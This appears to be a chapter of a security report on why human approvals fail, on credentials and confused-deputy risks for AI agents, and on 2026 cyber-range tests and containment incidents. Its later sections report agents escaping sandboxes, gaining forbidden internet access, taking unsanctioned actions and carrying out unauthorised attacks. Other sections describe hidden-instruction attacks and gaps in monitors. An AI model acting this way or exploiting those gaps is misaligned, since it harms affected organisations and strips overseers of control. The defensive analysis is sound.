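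Chrome did not let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, so those warnings were left out of its count. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers.

Extra clicks made little difference, since about 85% of Firefox users who reached the final confirmation box went ahead. Google had more success redesigning Chrome's warning to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. A warning can also be useful even when most people ignore it. DigiNotar's failure came out because one Gmail user asked about a warning.

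### Found drives and false emails

In April 2015 Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 USB drives around a University of Illinois campus for their study *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. People took 290 of the drives and opened files on 135, or 45% of those left out, the first within six minutes. More drives may have been plugged in, because the researchers could detect one only when someone opened a file on a computer with internet access.

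Of the finders who answered a survey, 68% said they had wanted to find the owner and 18% said they were curious. Finders opened 29% of the drives that had a return address and 45% of the plain ones. This difference fits a wish to return the drives, but it could be due to chance. Nearly half of the finders looked at holiday photos before anything that might have identified the owner.

A secure site can ban personal drives and disable its USB ports, so its staff should be less likely than students on a campus to plug in an unknown drive. But a rule aimed at reckless or disloyal employees will miss people who are trying to be helpful.

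Organisations often rely on training to change this kind of behaviour. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month test of such training on more than 19,500 staff at UC San Diego Health. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to none, and ran ten simulated phishing campaigns. Staff who clicked on the link saw a training page, or an error message if they were in the untrained group.

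Training lowered the average failure rate by only 2%, partly because over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Over 56% of staff clicked at least once during the study. The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than training did, with 1% or 2% of recipients clicking on some emails and more than 30% on others. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

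Even a dull email is likely to get a click if enough people receive it. If each of 500 recipients independently has a 1% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is about 99%.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that they accepted 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they paid more attention to a plan than to a single command.

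Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

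Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it published these results to support making the automated check its default. The testers were not risking their own work, so, like Sunshine's subjects, they may have felt safer than they would have at home, and 13.6% may be too low for people working on their own machines. The artificial setting does not explain the decline during a session as easily, because it was equally artificial throughout.

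By the same figures, the testers would have added little to the automated check, which missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of those, about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if people and software had failed independently. The testers and the software seem to have missed many of the same commands, so the two checks are not independent barriers.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. They were selective, since 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

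Another group in the same study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The 67% is not strictly comparable with the 40%, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. But the rule-writers also blocked fewer excessive actions overall. Yan describes a gap between stating a preference and committing to it.

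What the prompt shows also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user had told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file. The file had an innocent name, but the agent had built it from the raw invoices.

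| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the restriction and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, joined into one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

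Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped too, but with so few volunteers the difference between the last two displays could be chance. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Half of the requests in this study and 39% in Yan's were bad, a far higher share than in any real workplace. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request in a whole session and did much worse. The tasks differed too much to prove that rarity was the cause, but laboratory studies of baggage screening have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

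People also avoid being asked. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough about what would happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learns from its user's past approvals could therefore infer preferences the user doesn't have.

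### Why attention decays

Suppose a reviewer receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious. The reviewer flags 80% of the malicious ones and 2% of the harmless ones, which is better than the volunteers managed with any of the displays above. The number of flags is

(0.8 × 10) + (0.02 × 9,990) ≈ 8 + 200 = 208.

Only 8 of the 208 are real, and two malicious requests get through. The reviewer would need about 92 hours just to read all the requests at 33 seconds each.

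This reviewer raises 25 false alarms for each correct one, and every false alarm delays a colleague's work. The colleague complains at once, but a malicious request that gets through may not cause visible trouble for months. Most people in this position would start flagging fewer requests.

Suppose the reviewer now flags 20% of malicious requests and 0.2% of harmless ones. Of about 22 flags, two are correct, or 1 in 11. This looks better to a manager because there are fewer delays and a flag is more likely to be right, but eight of the ten malicious requests get through instead of two.

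Removing harmless requests from the queue would help more than telling the reviewer to concentrate. With the original rates of 80% and 2%, the results would be:

| Harmless requests | Malicious requests | Flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,990 | 10 | 208 | 4% |
| 990 | 10 | 28 | 29% |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 82% |

An automatic filter then has to approve the harmless requests, and any malicious request it approves by mistake never reaches the reviewer. A deployed agent also affects how many requests there are, and one that asks permission for everything will wear out its reviewer even if it isn't malicious.

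### Uber, MGM Resorts and Marks and Spencer

Many organisations confirm a login by sending a prompt to the employee's phone. In 2022 an attacker who had probably bought an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in with it, and each attempt sent the contractor a prompt. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the prompts blocked the attacker at first, but eventually the contractor accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and a number of internal tools.

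The contractor had apparently refused several requests, but the attacker kept asking, and one acceptance was enough. The prompt was also a poor way to learn whether something was wrong, because accepting was a quick way to stop the interruptions. FireEye's staff learned much more by asking an employee about his new phone.

Help desks often have to accept weaker proof of identity, because they exist partly to help people who have lost their usual means of proving who they are. Tech Newsday's *MGM Casino hacked by impersonation and malware gang* (2023) reports that the group behind the attack on MGM Resorts made fraudulent calls to employees and help desks to obtain login details. MGM shut down large parts of its network to contain the intruders, which disabled slot machines and hotel room keys. Palmeri (2023), in *MGM Resort's devastating computer hacking*, puts the lost profit at $100 million.

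Attackers entered the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer on 17 April 2025, and the company detected them two days later. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company's chairman, Archie Norman, told members of Parliament that the attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation" of a third-party user. Other news reports said that the impersonators had deceived an IT help desk. *How M&S responds to its cyber-attack could have a serious impact* (Tuncdogan, 2025) cites an estimated £300 million loss in that year's profits.

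Norman said that an attacker "only has to be lucky once" among 50,000 people, according to The Grocer. The hospital trial supports him, since more than half of the staff clicked on at least one bad link in eight months. A company of that size can limit what one deceived employee gives away, even though it cannot make every employee hard to fool.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, maintained it largely alone for years. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements in 2021. In 2022 other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained publicly that work was moving too slowly. Collin replied that he had been unwell and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby.

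Jia Tan had been helpful throughout and became a second maintainer. In February and March 2024 the account published two releases containing a backdoor that could have given its makers access to a very large number of servers. Jia Tan was by then entitled to publish releases, so nobody had to forge a signature or steal a key.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced his findings on 29 March, before the releases had reached most of the Linux versions that organisations run on their servers.

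The complaints worked on Collin partly because they seemed reasonable. The project did need help, and a tired maintainer ought to hand some of the work to a reliable contributor. Freund's discovery is poor evidence that review works as a control, since nobody had asked him to check the release and no procedure required him to investigate a half-second delay. Collin's position is common among volunteers whose software large organisations depend on. In 2026, an AI agent under test also put pressure on a maintainer.

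### Cleared people who carried secrets out

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of classified and sensitive documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified information with an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. All three had Top Secret clearances, used access they had been given, and carried material out of secure buildings themselves.

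Several million Americans hold clearances, so three famous leakers are weak evidence of how well vetting works in general. Their leaks were so damaging because each of them could read far more than their job required. Background investigations examine a person's past, so they would not have limited what these accounts could read.

Air Force investigators found that some of Teixeira's supervisors knew he was looking at intelligence he did not need but did not fully report it. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for system administrators, which made it harder for an administrator to copy data unobserved.

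### What makes a checkpoint hold

Participants in the DNS root key ceremony meet about four times a year, follow a script and have nothing else to do, so they have little chance to become careless through repetition. Operators of a busy network cannot treat every action that way, but they can reduce the number of requests by having people approve whole tasks instead of single commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for when something looks wrong.

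Approvers need information that the requester cannot alter. At Natanz, the early version of Stuxnet replayed old readings on the operators' screens. Hossain and colleagues get their information from a monitor that records what the agent did and ignores the agent's description of its own work. In a separate test, that monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would have had no warning of the rest.

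Anthropic's automated check uses a model that receives the user's messages and the agent's action, but not the agent's explanation, so the agent cannot use that explanation to influence the decision. A human approver could similarly examine the facts before reading the agent's reasons. However, in an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that its check let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In these failures, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as consent.

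A second approver helps most when both approvers are paying attention. If two people each catch 80% of bad requests independently, together they catch 96%. If each catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would catch about 25%, and probably fewer if each assumed the other had checked.

**Authority to refuse.** A help-desk worker whose manager counts completed calls has something to lose by refusing a caller, as Collin did when strangers were complaining about his project. IANA avoids much of this problem by choosing officers from outside organisations, who should have less to lose by stopping a ceremony. Refusals also need to last. Uber's contractor could reject a login request but, as far as the company's account shows, could not stop the next one from arriving.

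These checks take staff time, so an organisation can apply them to only a small share of its decisions. Anthropic has handed routine approvals to software but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems. A ministry could likewise save its best human checks for the short list of decisions it never delegates to an agent.

### What an agent could do without a body

| Failure | What the attacker needed | Could an AI agent do it remotely? |
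|---|---|---|
| Uber's login prompts | A password and repeated attempts | Yes |
| MGM Resorts and Marks and Spencer | A convincing impersonation | Yes, if it can use a convincing voice |
| XZ Utils | Useful code and more than two years of messages | Yes |
| Phishing emails | A message that some staff would believe | Yes |
| Dropped USB drives | Someone to put them where staff would find them | No |
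| Manning, Snowden and Teixeira | A cleared person to carry material out | No |

The attackers who worked remotely relied on writing, talking and patience. The XZ Utils operation took more than two years, and keeping a team of people working that long is expensive, so it looked like the work of a well-funded group. Running an AI agent for the same time would cost much less.

An agent that fooled a help desk or a maintainer would not be acting alone, because the deceived person would be helping it. The case is harder when a deployed agent describes an action accurately and its supervisor approves it without reading the description. The agent has deceived nobody, so the approval is better understood as a weak control, like a badly configured machine. An agent could obtain such approvals while acting alone, and many of the approvals in Yan's study and in Anthropic's experiment were of this kind.

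Attacks using dropped drives and stolen documents required someone on site. An agent could try to persuade an employee to do this, but it would depend on what the employee could carry past the guards and whether they went through with it. Requiring people to appear in person puts the same limit on impostors. If a help desk replaces lost login devices only in person, a caller cannot trick it into issuing one over the phone, but an employee who loses a device while travelling may be locked out until they return.

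## AI agents that hold keys and credentials of their own

An organisation that deploys an agent gives it an account, a key or a certificate, much as it would a new employee, so the agent does not have to get past a help desk or a card office as an impostor would. From then on, the trust infrastructure authenticates the agent, and its requests pass the signature checks that block outsiders.

Many agents do not have credentials of their own. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that coding agents usually inherit whatever passwords and access tokens are on the developer's computer. Anyone who copies such a token can use it from another machine, and the service that receives it can't tell the agent's actions from the developer's. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect AI models to outside tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and only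 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access.

### Authentication, authorisation and trustworthiness

When an agent asks to change a file, authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation establishes whether that party may make the change. Neither establishes whether the agent is trustworthy, meaning that it will act as the people who deployed it intend.

A certificate binds a public key to a name, so it supports only authentication. It may also list a role, but other software has to decide what that role allows, and the certificate doesn't describe how the agent behaves.

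In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured the difference in a simulation of eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority and team of five agents. They attacked agents in two of the organisations and added security checks one layer at a time. The table gives the share of attack attempts stopped, averaged over five AI models.

| Attack | No checks | Identity and certificate checks | Configuration and permission checks added |
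|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no credentials sends a request | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| One organisation asks another's agent to change records without authority | 15% | 13% | 71% |
| A different AI model runs under a valid certificate | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Material the agent reads contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% | 52% |

Certificates stopped the outsider every time but did not stop the swapped model, because the agent's key and certificate had not changed. They also made no real difference to the unauthorised changes or the hidden instructions. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 percentage points as noise.

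Without any checks in place, attacks failed only when the AI model refused to follow the hidden instructions. That defence is unreliable, since one model refused 93% of the time but two others never did.

Across all 14 types of attack, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%. These figures depend heavily on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose to include, and they inferred rather than measured some of the results for three of the 14.

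### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has authority a user lacks and is induced to use it on that user's behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, citing a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in that directory. The user didn't have permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

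Authentication cannot solve this problem because the request does come from the deputy. Authorisation often fails too, because the deputy is allowed to take the action it requests. Neither check shows whose purpose the request serves.

DigiNotar's hardware security module was a confused deputy because it signed whatever the certificate software sent it. An AI agent is easier to trick than a compiler, since anyone who can hide instructions in a document it reads may be able to control what it does.

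### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI said North Korea was responsible, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denies it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own investigation. The attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, partly by posing as a recruiter. They then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help take over the systems of two developers who worked on its wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to misuse the service that signs transactions.

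In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a column published four days after the theft, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) reports that Binance said no private keys had leaked. If so, the signing service was another confused deputy, with authority over the keys but no way to detect that thieves were using it. 이 also warns companies that successful authentication does not make the actions that follow legitimate.

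Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the attack was the victim's own AI tool. He considers every other step conventional and says none of them needed an AI model.

His view fits the published sequence of events but doesn't establish how much the tool contributed. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the other two without the tool. It is also unclear from press accounts whether they tricked the tool or used it with the engineer's access, and it would be a confused deputy only if they tricked it.

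People directed this theft, so it is not an example of an agent acting alone. It does suggest that an organisation should assume anyone who takes over an employee's computer can reach whatever an internal AI tool can reach.

### Keys an agent can use but not read

An organisation can keep an agent's key in a hardware security module or a similar chip. Sambrook and Sovio built such a system at Huawei and describe it in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026). They warn that the hardware only moves the problem from "read the key" to "convince the agent to invoke the key".

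Their main remedy depends on timing. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator records the digest of the file that the agent is supposed to sign, using a tool the agent cannot access. Software in front of the key then allows a signature only if

digest(file the agent submits) = digest(file the operator approved).

Sambrook and Sovio tested this with three AI models, which they gave ordinary signing tasks along with hidden instructions to do something else.

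| Attack | Protection in the comparison test | Successes in the comparison test | Successes with the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the agent to sign the wrong file | Key in the keystore, no other checks | 18 of 108 | 0 of 108 |
| Get the agent to reveal the key | None, with the key in an ordinary file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The 18 successes are the best evidence for the warning about persuasion, because the agents signed the wrong file even though no one had stolen the key.

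The zeros are less surprising because a different file has a different digest and an agent cannot reveal a key file that doesn't exist. The tests mainly confirmed that the software worked as designed. Sambrook and Sovio ran them on a program that imitates a hardware keystore, although the system also passed its functional tests on a real security chip. They left out a fourth model that resisted nearly every attack, so the successful attacks in the comparison test do not show how often agents in general would follow these instructions.

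An operator can record the digest of a software patch they have already reviewed, but when they ask an agent to find and fix a bug, there is no patch to review yet. In that case, Sambrook and Sovio's system has an AI model judge whether the agent's request matches what the operator originally asked for, and passes any request the model does not reject to a person.

The AI judge blocked every attack when the substitute file had an unrelated name, but none in 60 trials when the name was a plausible variation on the expected one. Sambrook and Sovio report this as a central finding and say that the system's security never depends on the judge.

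The protection depends on the person reviewing the requests, but no person took part in the experiment. In one set of tests, attacks on two models succeeded 87% and 100% of the time without the human check and never succeeded with it, because the requests timed out and the system treats a timeout as a refusal. In the tests of legitimate work, the system approved such requests automatically. If real reviewers let through 24% of unsafe requests, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best display, between 21% and 24% of these attacks would succeed.

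The AI judge also handled fewer than one request a second, which is fast enough for signing software releases but too slow for a login provider that issues tokens all day.

### One key per service, and approval on another device

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is a design for giving agents something like a passkey, a login key stored on a person's phone or computer that replaces a password. Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements.

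In this design, a separate program called the authenticator would hold the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service.

1. A person reads a plain-language description of what the agent may do and signs it with their own passkey. This "mandate" names the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
2. When the agent wants to use a service, the software running the agent takes the service's address from the live connection. The AI model cannot supply the address, so a message that directs it to a fake site does not get a signature that the real site would accept.
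3. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs it if the mandate allows the action.
4. For a high-risk action, the authenticator first sends a summary to the person's own device. The approval covers that action alone, and nobody can reuse it for another.

An agent may pass work to another agent only if its mandate permits this, and the second agent's mandate can never be broader.

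Separate keys would limit the damage from a confused agent, since a key for one service is useless at any other. But the agent could still do anything its mandate allows at the permitted services, as Ganesan acknowledges. On most desktop computers, the authenticator would also have to rely on ordinary software to identify the program requesting a signature, and an intruder with administrator access could defeat that check.

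Approval on a separate device is the most clearly out-of-band part of the design. But if the summary shows only that the agent wants to publish version 4.2 of a program, the approver still needs evidence from a source other than the agent that the new version is safe. Ganesan also recognises the risk of approval fatigue and says user studies are needed. Sites that ban personal phones would have to provide another device for approvals.

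### Checking what runs behind the certificate

Nguyen and Husain stopped the swapped model by comparing the agent's AI model, tools and standing instructions with an approved list. Their open-source package lets an organisation that receives a request run this comparison on someone else's agent. The attack results come from their simulation, not the package.

The comparison relies on a report from the computer that runs the agent. An intruder who controls that computer can send a false report, and the receiving organisation has no independent way to detect this. Nguyen and Husain have not built the hardware protection that might help.

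Even an accurate report shows only that the model is the approved one, so the check enforces an accreditation decision but does not show how the model behaves.

### NIST's work on agent identity

US standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). It proposes a project that would apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents and eventually produce a practical guide.

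Much of the paper is a list of questions for industry, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to link its actions to a human's authorisation. Another is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do. Most of the questions concern identity, permission and record-keeping, and two concern hidden instructions. Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to agents inside an enterprise, so it would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources.

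The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November talk by one of the paper's authors. NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" (for "Super Intelligence") instead of "AI".

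NIST ran a separate consultation on securing AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds a consensus among respondents that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but don't fully cover agents. Several companies called for each agent to have its own credentials and narrow permissions that can be revoked at machine speed.

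### An out-of-band decision, or a record of an in-band one?

A signature made with a hardware key shows that somebody approved an action only if a person made that decision outside the agent's control.

| Mechanism | What a person decides beyond the agent's reach | What the agent can still determine or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Digest recorded in advance | Exactly which file the agent may sign | When, or whether, to request the signature |
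| Signed mandate | Which services and actions to allow, and for how long | Every action within those limits |
| Approval on another device | Whether a particular action goes ahead | Which requests arrive, and often the evidence for them |
| Check of the agent's configuration | Which model, tools and instructions to approve | Everything the approved agent then does |
| Signed log | Nothing | Every action in the log |

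Recording a digest in advance comes closest to restoring an out-of-band decision. Like the supplier's phone number on file, the digest was recorded before the attacker could interfere. This works well for a finished software release or a new network configuration, if the operator examined the file on a machine the agent doesn't control. It is little use for open-ended work, which is the main reason for having an agent.

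Under a mandate, a person authorizes the agent once, at the start, and the agent makes every later decision. If it takes 1,000 actions under that mandate, the 1,000 signatures record the agent's choices. This is acceptable if the mandate is narrow enough that any combination of the actions it permits would be tolerable, but a vague mandate provides very little protection.

Signed logs are still useful because, when each agent has its own key, investigators can separate its actions from its supervisor's. Defenders can also shut out one agent without locking out everyone else. But revocation may come too late. Sambrook and Sovio's system could handle about 20 signatures a second without the AI judge. At that rate, an agent could produce 12,000 signatures in the ten minutes it might take a person to notice a problem and revoke its access. Their tests capped each session at 15 signatures. This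 limits the damage even if nobody notices, as long as the agent cannot keep opening new sessions.

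## What AI agents have done in tests and incidents

The best AI agents can take over a small, undefended company network on their own, and some agents have escaped from sandboxes that an AI company built to contain them. In every case, the machines involved were already connected to one another.

### Two practice networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of the most systematic tests. It tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers its first two ranges. One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. The other imitates an industrial control system, broadly the kind of target Stuxnet attacked, and takes seven.

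AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, giving each a fixed budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and anyone who can pay for the tokens can do this. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 for the whole attack, so the remaining ten steps take longer on average. On the industrial range, no run got past the third step.

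These results soon went out of date. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's new model finished the company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI by then estimated that a human would need 20 hours. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers in the industrial range and did not finish it, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could be chance. The industrial result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

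An agent's progress can look sudden when an attack takes many steps. If an agent passes each of 32 steps independently with probability *q*, its chance of taking over the network is *q*³². Raising *q* from about 96.3% to 98.4%, which cuts the failure rate at each step from 3.7% to 1.6%, doubles that chance from 30% to 60%. This model is crude because real agents can retry failed steps, but defenders who rely on a long attack route should expect that protection to disappear quickly as agents improve.

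AISI also estimates the length, in human working time, of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. They did so well on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure them properly, though only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

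Both ranges were easy targets. The agent started with access to a small, weakly protected network. It faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

### A harder network, with nobody watching

Some of these objections do not apply to AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's NCSC helped review its design. The range has separate domains for corporate work, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on its computers. Its builders did not deliberately include a way to break in. The agent began with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

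AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the five hours in its title is presumably the time of one of the faster runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

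| Range | Protection | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| Company network, 32 steps | Weak, no defenders | 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) |
| Industrial control system, 7 steps | Weak, no defenders | 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview) |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, but no people or AI responding to alerts | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The range had no real users for the agents to deceive, so they acted alone even in the strict sense. This is probably the best evidence so far against the idea that an agent can never widen its access without a person's decision.

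AISI lists many caveats, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and a standard Windows protection for login details, and that the machines lacked the latest security patches. It also notes that few organisations still run everything on their own premises, as Zero Energy does. Classified networks are often run this way, so in this respect the range may resemble them more than it resembles an ordinary company's network.

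A configuration mistake also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, which weakens the result as a test of the network's outer boundary. But specialists designed that network with security in mind and had it reviewed, and it still contained a mistake that an agent could use. An older network with thousands of machines probably contains more such mistakes.

The result impressed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that AI progress changes their "risk calculus".

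Irregular, an outside testing company, reports more reassuring results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in "fully hardened targets". The apparent conflict with AISI's findings may be due to different definitions of "hardened", since AISI's network lacked a protection and recent patches. Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although GPT-6 Astra was better at breaking in. If evasion means avoiding detection, as it usually does, agents' ability to attack has been improving faster than their ability to hide.

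### What defenders change

Few published tests have included an active opponent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers with and without AI defenders on commercial training networks, an academic benchmark and two military-grade ranges of about 15 and 20 machines. The attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time without defenders, depending on the scenario, and between 0% and 55% of the time with them.

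The two ranges overlap, so defenders did not make every network safe. Attackers used login credentials every time they moved successfully from one machine to another, much as the SolarWinds attackers did after their first entry. The researchers found that monitoring mattered most.

In several tests, a small model that an organisation can run on its own premises defended as well as the leading model. In a simulated company, it noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while the leading model took two hours. A site behind an air gap could run such a defender without a connection to an outside supplier.

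If someone had noticed GPT-6.2 Astra within two hours on Zero Energy, they would have had more than 13 hours left in a typical run to shut it out. This comparison favors defenders because the attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* were older models on different networks, and defenders must still remove an intruder after noticing it. Still, it suggests that the lack of defenders is the most important of AISI's caveats for a network with staff on duty at night.

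### Spies and government networks

People have also used agents in real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, or to decide what data to take. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work.

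These percentages are Anthropic's own estimate, and it is unclear what 80% of an intrusion means. A count of actions would include thousands of trivial ones by the model and could understate the importance of the few human decisions.

Claude had willing human helpers throughout, but they mainly supplied judgement, which they could do from anywhere. Nobody is reported to have carried a drive or collected a card. An agent that could make the same half-dozen decisions well would not have needed their help.

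Evidence of autonomous attacks on governments is weaker. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), suspected Chinese actors had "reportedly deployed autonomous capabilities" against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. This is a second-hand claim from a consultancy that sells cyber services to governments, and it does not specify whether the agents gained access.

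*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that during testing its agents carried out several unauthorised cyberattacks, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. A public website is a very different target from a classified network, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of an agent acting alone inside a classified network.

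### The containment failures of 2026

Three incidents in 2026 did most to change opinions about whether software can contain an agent.

- In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- Later that month, agents under test at AISI took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, directed at real people and organisations.
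- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was not supposed to have internet access obtained some anyway, and the company paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under evaluation gained access to real organisations.

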